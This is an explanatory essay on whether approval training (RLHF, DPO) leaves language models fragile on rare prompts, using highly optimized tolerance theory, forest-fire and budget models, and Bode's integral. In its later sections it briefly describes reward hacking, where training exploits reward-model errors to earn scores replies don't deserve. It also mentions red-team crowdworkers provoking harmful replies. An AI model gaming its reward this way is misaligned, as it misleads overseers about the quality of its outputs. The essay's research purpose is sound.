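# Does training language models for human approval make them robust to common inputs but fragile to rare ones?

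## How approval training works, and three things "fragile to rare inputs" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Companies turn the network into an assistant by training it further, and much of this training rewards the answers that people prefer. Approval training is a general name for that practice, whether the reward comes directly from people or from a model trained to predict their ratings. Its main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summarization, and by 2022 on general-purpose assistants.

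In engineering, Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimized tolerance (HOT) holds that a system optimized against expected disturbances performs well on those but becomes fragile to unexpected ones. The idea that approval training has the same effect on language models is a hypothesis. "Fragile to rare inputs" can mean at least three things here, and each requires different evidence.

### One prompt, from base model to assistant

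Approval training starts with a base model, a language model that has been pretrained on text but not trained further, and that simply continues the text it is given. *Lecture 1*, a set of slides that accompanies Lambert's book, gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. After the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model wrote George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The continuation is plausible as text, but it doesn't stop where an answer would.

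A base model given the request "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" might answer it, or might just as well continue with more requests in the same style, because pages of such requests exist on the web. OpenAI's researchers made up this request to illustrate what customers were sending to InstructGPT, an early assistant that the company built from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, which are still the usual way to explain the process.

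The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A paid labeler writes a good reply to the career prompt, such as a list of five sensible ideas, and training raises the probability of that reply token by token. Ouyang and colleagues did this for about 13,000 prompts. The model learns the form of an answer, but a single example reply doesn't show which of two decent lists is better.

That information comes from labelers' rankings of four to nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs to compare. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the reply's score. Training adjusts the scores until the difference between two replies' scores matches the log odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. If two career lists score the same, the model predicts a 50% chance that the labeler picks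 either one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the labeler picks the higher-scoring list, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

These scores are rough. Labelers in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the labelers predicted the choices of the others with about 70% accuracy, so on familiar kinds of prompt the reward model does nearly as well as could be expected. But the comparison data covered some kinds of prompt far more than others. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the customer prompts, brainstorming (which includes the career prompt) 11.2%, and extracting information from a text 1.9%. More than 96% of the whole dataset was in English. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) argues that with so little feedback to learn from, a reward model will assign inaccurate values to inputs unlike those in its training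 data. The reward error is the difference between the score an output receives and the score it should receive.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, no human writes or ranks anything. The SFT model receives the career prompt and produces a list, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring lists more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this. If the training goes far enough, the model learns to produce replies that the reward model overrates. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparison data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimized an assistant against one of them. The scores from both reward models rose together up to about 150,000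 training samples. After that, the scores from the reward model used in training were higher than those from the other.

Training usually limits how far the model moves from a reference model, here the SFT model, with a KL penalty. This takes the logarithm of how much more probable a reply has become than it was under the SFT model, multiplies it by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from the reply's score. If a career list becomes 100 times as probable, the logarithm is about 4.6, so its score drops by 4.6λ. The larger λ is, the closer the assistant stays to the SFT model and the less the reward model's scores influence it. The penalty preserves the reference model's behavior, including its bad habits, and applies only to prompts that come up in training. Lambert notes that many recent training runs for reasoning models omit it.

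### Approval as one pressure among several

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the ranked pairs. DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model. Chaudhari and colleagues describe it as a reformulation of the objective that replaces reinforcement learning. In DPO's basic form, the model writes no new replies during training, so it learns only from those already in the dataset. This is still approval training, because people's preferences determine which reply in each pair is favored.

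Other training signals involve human approval only indirectly or not at all. A second language model can compare answers instead of a person. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this AI feedback as easy to scale but liable to inherit the judging model's biases. For some tasks, a program can check the result. A unit test, for example, passes or fails a piece of code whether or not anyone likes it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sorts post-training, which is everything after pretraining, by what the model learns from: example answers, a learned judge of preference, or a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

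Current assistants typically go through all of these. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, companies seldom run the three-step pipeline just once; they keep revising the preference data, reward models, safety policies and test prompts. So when a deployed model fails on an unusual request, approval training is one of several possible causes.

### Rare inputs, rare outputs, severe failures

A rare input is a kind of prompt, user or situation that makes up a small share of the model's inputs. We have to count kinds because almost every prompt is rare word for word. Very few people will type the exact career request above, but it belongs to a category that makes up a ninth of the customer prompts. The same prompt can therefore be common or rare, depending on the grouping one chooses.

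An input can also be rare in use without being rare in training. Bai and colleagues paid crowdworkers to provoke their models into harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and trained on the resulting comparisons. Few ordinary customers make such requests. Developers can over-represent a kind of prompt in training if they think of it beforehand, so the hard cases for the hypothesis are the prompts that nobody thought of.

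Rare outputs are different from rare inputs. Chaudhari and colleagues describe text generation as two random steps. A prompt is drawn from the distribution of what users send, and then the model samples its reply, token by token, from its own probabilities. Either step can produce a rare event. A model that gives a dangerous reply to any ordinary prompt once in 10,000 draws would produce about 100 dangerous replies over a million prompts, without any rare input. A model that is always safe on ordinary prompts but always fails on one kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 would also produce about 100.

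The two models produce the same total of bad replies, but a tester has to look for them in different ways. Drawing many replies to any prompt will reveal the first model's fault. Finding the second model's fault takes the right kind of prompt, and even a million replies to the career prompt would not reveal it. The first fault can affect any user by chance, whereas a person whose circumstances produce the second model's bad prompt will meet the failure every time. HOT concerns unexpected disturbances from outside the system, so only the second model resembles its prediction. A count of rare bad replies that doesn't separate the two faults is therefore not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

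Severity is how much harm a failure does when it happens, which is separate from how rare the input is. A wrong dose in reply to a common question about a common medicine is severe, while a clumsy translation from a little-used language is rare and mostly harmless. Pairwise comparison records severity poorly. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the format's main weakness is that it may hide how strongly a person prefers one reply. A labeler who rejects a career list because it is dull records the same preference as one who rejects it because it recommends something dangerous.

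Severe failures can also be too rare to measure on everyday traffic. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark replies that contained violent or sexual content, gave harmful advice or encouraged abuse, but the labelers marked too few to show a significant difference between the models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the rates for several of these categories were equally low before and after training. This is reassuring about ordinary customers' prompts, but it doesn't establish how the models respond to unusual ones.

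### Three claims

Suppose that rare inputs are 1% of prompts and, for now, that every failure is equally harmful. Before training, the model fails on 10% of common inputs and 20% of rare ones. Training lowers the failure rate on common inputs to 1%. The table shows two possible outcomes for rare inputs.

| | Failure rate, common inputs | Failure rate, rare inputs | Failures per 100,000 prompts | Share from rare inputs |
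|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 20% | 10,100 | about 2% |
| After training, rare inputs safer | 1% | 10% | 1,090 | about 9% |
| After training, rare inputs worse | 1% | 30% | 1,290 | about 23% |

Relative neglect means that training improves behaviour proportionally less on rare inputs than on common ones. In the middle row, for example, the failure rate fell to a tenth of its original value on common inputs but only to half on rare ones. The comparison has to be proportional because the failure rate fell by ten percentage points on rare inputs and nine on common ones, so percentage points alone would show no neglect.

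Absolute worsening means that training makes behaviour on rare inputs worse than before. It happens only in the bottom row, where the failure rate on rare inputs rises from 20% to 30%. Total failures still fall by 87%, so a developer who tracked only the average would see a large improvement.

Concentration means that a larger share of the remaining harm comes from rare inputs. It occurs in both outcomes. In the middle row, every group of users is safer than before, yet rare inputs cause about 9% of failures, up from 2%. A rising share is therefore weak evidence of damage, because reducing common failures is enough to produce it.

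Relative neglect and concentration are equivalent only when the mix of prompts is fixed and every failure does equal harm. If users of the safer model in the middle row began to send three times as many rare prompts, those prompts would cause about 24% of failures, slightly more than in the bottom row, even though the model had not changed. Unequal harm shifts the shares even more. If a failure on a rare input did ten times the harm of one on a common input, rare inputs would account for 17% of the harm before training and about half of it in the middle row.

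The strongest form of the hypothesis, that approval training makes a model more fragile on rare inputs than it was before, requires absolute worsening. Relative neglect is a much milder criticism, and most people would accept the middle row as a good trade-off, though those whose prompts are in the 1% might not.

### What to compare with what

Testing for absolute worsening requires the least data, just failure rates on the same rare inputs before and after training. Testing for relative neglect also requires those rates for common inputs. Testing for concentration requires all of these rates, plus how often each kind of input occurs in use and how much harm each failure does. "Before" can mean several things, and the choice of baseline determines what a result can be attributed to. Studies often supply only one of the comparisons.

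Comparing a base model with the finished assistant tests post-training as a whole. Part of any difference will come from format, since a base model often doesn't attempt the task. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt began with a few worked examples. The starting point is even less clear with newer base models, which developers now make more flexible through better data and an extra stage called midtraining (*Lecture 1*). Model size also matters. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests given without examples, but raised those of their larger models.

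Comparing InstructGPT with its base model, GPT-3, gives weak evidence for each side. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. GPT-3 usually did not follow such instructions without careful prompting. This suggests that training did not make the model worse in absolute terms on those inputs, though the researchers tested them only informally. But RLHF lowered performance below GPT-3's on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI's explanation was that training only on customer tasks can make a model worse at others. Mixing some of the original pretraining text back in removed much of the loss.

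To separate the effects of approval training from those of imitation, we have to compare an SFT model with the RLHF model made from it. Both have learned to answer in the right form, so the difference between them is the optimization for people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues used their SFT model as the baseline for their main results, but those results measure labelers' preferences on typical customer prompts, so they provide little evidence about rare ones.

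Even a clear gap between SFT and RLHF would not show whether the cause was human approval or hard optimization against any score. Separating the two requires training the same starting model with the same algorithm on the same prompts but with a different reward, such as one computed by a program. Bai and colleagues did part of this by training some assistants on preferences about helpfulness alone and others on preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness-only assistants were far easier to provoke into harmful replies. However, both rewards came from human preferences, and the second also brought in the crowdworkers' hostile prompts. The experiment is good evidence that it matters what people approve of and on which prompts, but it doesn't show whether approval does worse than a unit test would.

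## How optimizing for expected disturbances creates fragility elsewhere

A designer with limited means of protection does best on average by guarding against likely disturbances first. The theory of highly optimized tolerance (HOT) describes how this strategy leaves a system vulnerable to unlikely ones. Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle, a control theorist, developed it in the late 1990s to explain why power grids, living cells and computer networks absorb everyday disturbances but occasionally collapse after a very small one. They first made the argument with a simple model of a forest, and later with an optimization problem small enough to solve by hand.

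### The forest model

*Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1998) describes a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which holds one tree or is empty. One spark lands at random. If it lands on an empty square, nothing burns. If it lands on a tree, the fire spreads to every connected tree and stops at empty squares. The yield is the share of squares that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over everywhere the spark might land. Each empty square in a firebreak therefore means one fewer tree but may save many others.

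Suppose someone plants the trees at random. The yield rises as the forest gets denser, up to a critical density where the scattered clumps of trees join into one cluster that spans the grid. Above that density, a single spark can burn most of the forest, and the yield falls towards zero as the grid fills up.

A planter who knows where sparks tend to land can do far better. In Carlson and Doyle's example, sparks are most likely in the upper left corner, and their probability falls off from there like the tail of a bell curve. By their formula, a spark in the opposite corner is around 10^20 times less likely. They first designed a forest by filling the grid with trees and searching for the best places to cut straight firebreaks. They also tried starting with an empty grid and adding one tree at a time, always on the square that kept the expected yield highest. This second method reached yields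 above 0.9, even though it examines only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts.

Both methods place many firebreaks where sparks are common, which divides the trees into small patches, and few where sparks are rare, which leaves large patches. Most fires are therefore small, but a spark in a quiet region burns many trees. Fire sizes follow a power law, so the chance of a fire of at least a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. This makes very large fires much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The sparks followed a thin-tailed distribution, so the heavy tail in fire sizes came from the design.

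Carlson and Doyle list four signature features of a HOT system:

- high yields under the disturbances that the designer planned for
- extreme sensitivity to design flaws and unforeseen disturbances
- a specialized, orderly structure
- power laws in the sizes of failures

They consider the power laws the least important of the four.

The sensitivity appears when either the sparks or the firebreaks differ from the plan. If a forest designed for bell-curve sparks meets sparks that are equally likely everywhere, large fires become more common than small ones, because sparks now land most often in the large patches, where the planter had expected them to be rare. One tree in the wrong square of a firebreak can also do harm by letting fire spread from one patch to the next. In a randomly planted forest, by contrast, one extra tree makes little difference, and the distribution of fire sizes doesn't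 depend on where sparks tend to land.

Even when the pattern of sparks changes, the designed forest is unlikely to do worse than a randomly planted forest of the same density, which would burn almost completely after nearly any spark. But it does worse than its planter expected, and it might also do worse than a forest with evenly spaced firebreaks, which is the best layout when sparks are equally likely everywhere. Whether optimization has made a system fragile therefore depends on which alternative design it is compared with.

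At the time, the best-known explanation of power laws in nature was self-organized criticality (SOC). According to SOC, a system's own dynamics drive it to a critical point, like the density at which the randomly planted forest first connects from side to side. Events of all sizes then occur, and the resulting structures are random and fractal. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) explains that HOT begins instead with systems made of many different parts, which natural selection or engineers have fitted together. Carlson and Doyle's forest, planted tree by tree, passed through the critical density without any change in behaviour and produced power laws over a range of higher densities.

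### Dividing a fixed budget

The forest mixes the effect of optimization with the geometry of a grid. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, removed most of the geometry. Their probability-loss-resource (PLR) model has a list of possible events. Event i has probability pᵢ, and the designer assigns it an amount rᵢ of some protective resource, such as firebreaks. The more protection an event has, the smaller the loss lᵢ when it happens:

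lᵢ = (c/b)(rᵢ^(−b) − 1)

The constant c sets the scale of the losses, and the exponent b sets how strongly they respond to protection. The loss is zero when r = 1 and grows without limit as r approaches zero. For forest fires, Doyle and Carlson derive b = 2 from geometry. Placing firebreaks twice as densely halves the width of each patch, which cuts its area to a quarter. Splitting a long document into twice as many web pages halves the length of each page, so b = 1.

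The designer wants the smallest expected loss, the sum of pᵢlᵢ, but the rᵢ can't add up to more than a budget R. To find the optimum, suppose the designer moves a tiny amount of protection from one event to another. An extra unit on event i reduces the expected loss by pᵢ · c · rᵢ^(−(1+b)), which is the probability of the event times the slope of its loss curve. As long as this marginal saving is larger for one event than for another, moving protection to that event pays. The process ends when the marginal saving is the same for all events:

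pᵢ · c · rᵢ^(−(1+b)) = μ

Here μ is a constant, the Lagrange multiplier of the problem, and its value follows from the requirement that the rᵢ add up to R. Solving for rᵢ shows that each event should receive protection in proportion to pᵢ^(1/(1+b)). (This holds as long as no event would receive more than 1, at which point it causes no loss and needs no further protection.)

When b = 1, the rule makes protection proportional to the square root of probability, so an event that is 100 times rarer gets a tenth of the protection. The rare event gets more protection relative to its probability, but the loss when it happens is much larger. The losses differ because the optimum equalizes how much the next unit of protection would reduce the average loss, whichever event it is spent on. A saving on a rare event counts for little in that average, so another unit there can reduce the average as much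 as a unit on a common event only if the rare event's loss is large and the unit would reduce it a lot.

The same formulas lead to a power law. The designer accepts larger losses from rarer events, and if the events cover the range of sizes densely enough, the chance of a loss of at least l falls roughly as l^(−1/b).

### An example with two events

Suppose, for example, that b = c = R = 1, so that the loss is 1/r − 1, and that a common event has probability 0.99 and a rare one 0.01.

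If the designer divides the budget equally, each event gets 0.5 and causes a loss of 1, so the mean loss is also 1. Extra protection would then reduce the mean loss by 3.96 per unit if spent on the common event, but by only 0.04 if spent on the rare one. The designer therefore shifts protection to the common event until both rates are about 1.20. The common event then gets about 0.91 of the budget and causes a loss of about 0.10, while the rare one gets about 0.09 and causes a loss of about 9.95.

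The mean loss falls to about 0.20, a fifth of what it was under the equal division. Half of the remaining loss now comes from an event that happens 1% of the time. The table shows this design and some alternatives, and how each would perform if the rare event's true probability were 10% instead of 1%.

| Design | Loss, common event | Loss, rare event | Mean loss if rare event is 1% | Mean loss if rare event is 10% |
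|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division, R = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest mean loss, R = 1 | 0.10 | 9.95 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| Lowest mean loss, R = 0.5 | 1.20 | 20.9 | 1.40 | 3.17 |
| Lowest mean squared loss, R = 1 | 0.32 | 3.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

If the rare event's true probability is 10%, the optimized design has a mean loss of about 1.09, slightly worse than the equal division. A designer who knew the right probability could have reduced the mean loss to 0.60. The optimized design and the equal division have the same mean loss when the rare event's probability is about 9%, so the designer has to underestimate it about ninefold before the equal division is better. Optimization does create a vulnerability here, but a modest error in the estimates doesn't cancel its benefits.

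Doyle and Carlson point out that such errors matter most for events with small estimated probabilities, since these get the least protection. They add that an error can cause a loss about as large as the largest event. An event the designer never thought of gets no protection, so its loss in the formula would be infinite, though in a real forest it could be no larger than the forest.

The rare event's loss rose from 1 to 9.95 because the designer took protection away from it. A larger budget lowers that loss. With R = 0.5, the optimized losses are about 1.20 for the common event and 20.9 for the rare one. If the designer then doubles the budget and optimizes again, the common event's loss falls by more than 90% and the rare event's by just over half. Both events are better protected than before, but the rare event improves less, so its share of the mean loss rises from 15% to 50%.

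Shifting a fixed budget away from an equal division causes all three. If the budget also grows, the PLR model predicts absolute worsening only when the designer takes enough protection away from the rare event to outweigh that growth. For example, dividing R = 0.5 equally gives a loss of 3 for each event, and moving from there to the optimum for R = 1 more than triples the rare event's loss, even though the budget doubles.

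### Paying to avoid disasters

Minimizing the mean loss treats a 1% chance of losing 10 as no worse than a certain loss of 0.1. Many people would consider the gamble worse, especially if losing 10 would ruin them. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) argues that maximizing the yield is a poor goal even when the firebreaks are perfect and the planter knows exactly where sparks tend to fall, because the power law makes ruinous fires too frequent.

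Newman and colleagues replaced the yield with a utility that drops faster and faster as the fire grows. A planter who maximizes this utility builds more protection into the regions where sparks are rare. The researchers call the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD. The sizes of small fires still follow the power law, but large fires are rarer than that law predicts. If the planter is risk-averse enough, the chance of a fire falls to zero as its size approaches that of the whole forest.

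In the forest model, this safety lowers average yield only slightly. On a 128-by-128 grid, the design with the highest average yield achieved 0.904, a strongly risk-averse design 0.900, and an even more cautious one 0.888. Newman and colleagues conclude that HOT's power laws depend on the extra assumption that the designer is indifferent to risk. They add that caution could reduce average performance more in other models, including the PLR model.

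A simple way to represent risk aversion in the two-event example is to minimize the mean squared loss, which makes a loss of 10 count 100 times as much as a loss of 1. This gives a loss of about 0.32 for the common event and 3.15 for the rare one. The worst case is less than a third as bad as when minimizing the mean loss, but the mean loss rises from about 0.20 to 0.35. Risk aversion therefore reduces the neglect of the rare event, but its loss is still larger than under equal division.

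The cautious design also performs better when the estimated probability is wrong. If the rare event's true probability is 10%, the design's mean loss is about 0.60, almost exactly what a designer who knew the true probability would have achieved. Newman and colleagues conjectured, but didn't test, that a COLD forest has a similar benefit. Its largest patches are smaller, so less should burn if a firebreak has a gap or a spark is unexpected. Carlson and Doyle had already noted that engineers often use a cruder remedy, stopping somewhat short of the highest possible yield.

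### A conservation law for feedback

Doyle and his collaborators extended the idea well beyond forests under the name "robust yet fragile". *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* (Manning, Carlson and Doyle, 2005) uses the phrase for systems that withstand common disturbances but may be extremely fragile to rare ones or to even small design flaws. The most rigorous support for such a trade-off is Bode's integral, a result from control theory.

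A feedback controller measures how far a system has strayed from its target and pushes it back. An autopilot does this when a gust tilts an aircraft. Some disturbances change slowly, like a steady crosswind, and others oscillate quickly, like turbulence. For each frequency ω, the sensitivity |S(ω)| is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback. A sensitivity of 0.5 means the controller halves the effect, and a sensitivity of 2 means it doubles it. Feedback can amplify a disturbance because a correction takes time to act. If the disturbance has reversed by then, the correction pushes in the same direction.

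Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of the sensitivity over all frequencies:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

Frequencies where the controller reduces disturbances contribute negative amounts, and those where it amplifies them contribute positive amounts. The total must be zero, so reducing disturbances at some frequencies means amplifying them at others. A controller that halves disturbances over one band of frequencies must, for example, double them over another band of the same width or amplify them by about 7% over a band ten times as wide. Stein (2003) compares the logarithm of sensitivity to dirt that a designer can shovel from one place to another but never get rid of.

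In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer states the law for linear systems with one input and one output whose properties don't change over time. The law also requires that the system be stable both with and without the controller, and that its response fade quickly enough at high frequencies. If the response fades only in proportion to 1/ω, the total can be negative, as Frazzoli shows in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (2011), so feedback can reduce disturbances more than it amplifies them overall. If the system is unstable without its controller, like a broomstick balanced on a fingertip, the total is positive, and the designer must accept extra amplification at some frequencies.

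Stein pointed out that physical equipment responds predictably only up to some frequency, the available bandwidth, so all the amplification has to fit below it. Without that limit, a designer could keep the amplification small by spreading it over an endless range of high frequencies. Stein applied this to the X-29, an experimental aircraft that was unstable without computer control. In Grauer's reconstruction of the calculation, an available bandwidth of 40 radians per second means that the controls amplify some disturbances by a factor of about 1.7. A factor of 1.3 or less would have guaranteed one of the military's standard stability margins. Design teams had argued for years about why they couldn't meet that requirement. Grauer confirmed Stein's general point but found that he had misjudged what limits the bandwidth. The aircraft's structural vibrations, for instance, begin at about 70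 radians per second, not 40. Although the law is exact, its implications for a given machine depend on an estimate of the available bandwidth, which experts can get wrong.

Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, define fragility as the logarithm of sensitivity and call Bode's result a "conservation of fragility" law. They argue that similar trade-offs constrain evolution and engineering. More elaborate controllers can ease the constraint but not remove it. They advise designers to put the fragility where it is tolerable and where uncertainty is small.

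The "frequency" in Bode's integral is how fast a disturbance oscillates, not how often it occurs, so the theorem alone doesn't imply fragility to rare disturbances. A designer who follows Csete and Doyle's advice will tend to create that fragility by putting the amplification at frequencies where disturbances seldom occur. A careless designer could instead make the system fragile to common disturbances.

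Bode's integral also doesn't prove that every complex system has such a trade-off. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, list comparable limits in communication, computation and thermodynamics, and say Bode's most explicitly combines robustness with fragility. But they concede that the theories behind these limits rest on largely unrelated assumptions and are a poor foundation for a single theory of robustness. They also insist that anyone making a claim about robustness has to name the property that should stay the same and the disturbances that might change it. Without both, the claim that a particular system is "robust yet fragile" is too vague to test.

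### Criticism of HOT as a theory

HOT first drew attention as an explanation of power laws, but a power law is weak evidence for HOT because many unrelated processes produce one. One such process is "rich get richer" growth, in which things that are already large grow faster. *Complex Systems* (2011), a survey of the field, reports that researchers now see several mechanisms at work and that a unified theory probably doesn't exist. It adds that HOT may fit some observations better than SOC does. It can also be hard to tell whether data follow a power law. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, can look like a power law over a limited range of sizes. Like many real distributions, HOT's isn't a perfect power law.

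Doyle and Carlson compared the PLR model with data on 4,284 fires on United States Fish and Wildlife Service land and 130,000 web file transfers at Boston University. The values of b that they had derived from geometry, 2 for fires and 1 for web files, fitted both datasets closely. For forest fires, b = 2 means that the chance of a fire of at least a given size is proportional to that size to the power −0.5. In the standard SOC model, the chance falls more slowly with size, with a power of about −0.15.

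However, Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that nobody had deliberately optimized these forests or websites as a whole. They also report that the power law for recent fires doesn't seem to differ much from the one for historical fires without human intervention. If forests that nobody designed produce the same power law, it can't be evidence of design. Doyle and Carlson suggest that the pattern may come from how fires spread, with a front advancing until it meets a natural or man-made barrier. This may well be right, but it would mean that optimization explains much less of the pattern.

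The PLR model can also be criticized for assuming part of its result. Its losses follow a power law partly because the formula linking loss to protection is itself a power law. When b = 0, that link is logarithmic, and the same optimization produces no power law. This criticism applies less to the forest model, because it contains only trees, thin-tailed sparks and a rule for how fire spreads.

Different versions of HOT also predict different exponents. Newman and colleagues solved a version of the forest model in which patch size varies smoothly across the forest, and obtained an exponent of 1.5 in two dimensions, far from the 0.5 of real fires. Manning and colleagues traced the difference to the density of firebreaks. In a one-dimensional model with sharp cuts, they found that small events, which occur in regions with many cuts, matched the smooth version, while large events, which occur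 in regions with few cuts, matched the PLR model. This reconciles the versions, but it means that HOT can accommodate more than one exponent, so a match with any single number is less impressive.

In the two-event example, when the budget is fixed and the goal is the lowest mean loss, the less likely event gets less protection, whatever the shape of the tail. Whether a real system works this way is doubtful, and the shape of the tail doesn't settle the question. Carlson and Doyle propose testing this more directly by rearranging the system slightly or replacing its specialized parts with random ones. If either change radically alters its behaviour, it is probably a HOT system. For language models, we first need to know whether approval training has anything like a fixed budget that it shifts from rare inputs to common ones.

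## Whether the theory's assumptions hold for approval training

Approval training has limited resources, since developers can pay for only so many human comparisons and training steps, and a model has only so many parameters. But the PLR model's budget forces a trade-off because protection against one event can't help with another, whereas most of what goes into training a language model can help with many kinds of prompt at once. In an idealized version of approval training, common and rare prompts don't compete at all, so any fragility of the HOT kind must come from the ways real training falls short of that ideal.

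### Mapping the model onto training

| PLR model | Approval training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A kind of prompt | The kinds depend on how one groups prompts |
| Probability of the event | The kind's share of use | Its share of the training data may differ |
| Loss | Expected harm from the replies | Training reduces disapproval, which can differ from harm |
| Resource | Comparisons, training steps and model capacity | The same resource can serve many kinds of prompt |
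| Budget | The total of these | Developers can enlarge it |

Doyle and Carlson consider two of their assumptions the strongest: events are independent, and protecting against an event doesn't change its probability. The second is doubtful for assistants, because people bring more tax questions to a model that answers them well. Websites have the same problem, since splitting up a document affects which parts people open. But Doyle and Carlson report that website models that allow for this give results much like the simple model's, so the assumption may not matter much for assistants either.

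A more serious mismatch is that approval training shares resources across prompts. A firebreak in one valley does nothing for the next valley, but a single comparison between two replies changes parameters that the reward model uses to score replies to every prompt. That change may make the scores for other prompts better or worse, depending on what those prompts have in common with the one compared.

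### The exact optimum ignores frequency

Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize this average over prompts:

Σₓ p(x) [ E r(x,y) − λ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of prompts that are x, and E r(x,y) is the average score of the trained model's replies y. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities π have moved from the reference model's, π_ref, on that prompt. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, start from this objective and give its known solution:

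π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that grows with the reply's score, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The best probabilities for a prompt's replies don't depend on the prompt's frequency, p(x). Each prompt has its own term in the sum and its own probabilities to adjust, so the best choice for one prompt doesn't restrict the choice for any other. Multiplying a term by 0.01 instead of 0.99 changes how much it adds to the total, but not which probabilities maximize it. Suppose the reference model gives two replies equal probability, the better one scores 1 point higher, and λ is 0.5. The better reply's probability then rises to 88%, whether the prompt appears one time in ten or one time in a million.

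A fixed budget for the KL divergence doesn't bring the trade-off back. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe training as maximizing the average score while keeping the average divergence below a limit K. This limit resembles the PLR budget, but a firebreak uses the same amount of that budget wherever it goes, and only its benefit depends on how often sparks land nearby. In training, a rare prompt adds little to either the average score or the average divergence. Its frequency multiplies both, so it cancels.

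If the scores are accurate, then, the exact optimum treats rare prompts as well as common ones.

### Shared parameters and limited training

Real training adjusts one set of parameters shared by all prompts, so it can't set the probabilities for each prompt separately, and improving the model on some prompts can make it worse on others. For example, a model with a single parameter θ might have a loss of θ² on common prompts and (θ − 1)² on rare ones, which make up 1% of the total. If θ starts at 0.5, both losses are 0.25. Minimizing the average loss moves θ to 0.01, which cuts the loss on common prompts to almost zero but raises the loss on rare prompts to 0.98, nearly four times its starting value. The model therefore gets worse on rare prompts in absolute terms, through the same mechanism as in HOT.

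The conflict disappears if the model has a second parameter, since each kind of prompt can then have its own setting. It also disappears if both kinds need the same setting, because the rare prompts then benefit fully from training on the common ones.

Short training can leave rare prompts neglected even when they don't conflict with common ones. If each kind of prompt has its own parameter, plain gradient descent updates each parameter in proportion to how often its prompts appear. By the time the error in the common parameter has fallen to 1% of its original size, the error in the rare one has fallen by only about 5%. The error on rare prompts never grows, and longer training would close the gap. Most developers use optimizers that rescale the updates for each parameter, which would also narrow the gap.

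Li and colleagues' results give some reason to expect training on common prompts to help with rare ones. In their setup, the reward is a weighted sum of features that prompts and replies share, so learning a feature's weight from one prompt improves the model on every prompt with that feature. If the training prompts cover all the features well enough, training recovers the correct weights exactly. Under a weaker coverage condition, the shortfall in average performance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts.

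An average shortfall of 0.01 could still mean a shortfall of 1 on a group that makes up 1% of prompts. Li and colleagues also assume that training uses the true rewards, so they don't account for errors in a reward model. Their theorem supports the idea that a rare combination of familiar features is fairly safe, but this doesn't extend to a prompt that depends on a feature missing from the training data.

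InstructGPT can follow instructions in languages that hardly appeared in its fine-tuning data, which is consistent with this. Aouad and colleagues also tested their reward models on 128 prompts outside the training set, and found that comparisons on other prompts improved the replies chosen for these. But they report averages over all 128, so their experiment doesn't show whether the most unusual prompts benefited less.

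### Thin reward data

A reward model can also be less accurate on rare prompts because it has seen fewer comparisons of that kind. Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, argues that this is the root of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores with replies that don't deserve them. In his account, optimization exploits the reward model's errors on rare cases. The paper gives a theoretical bound in which one part of the error on rare inputs shrinks with the square root of the number of rare examples, but it reports no experiments.

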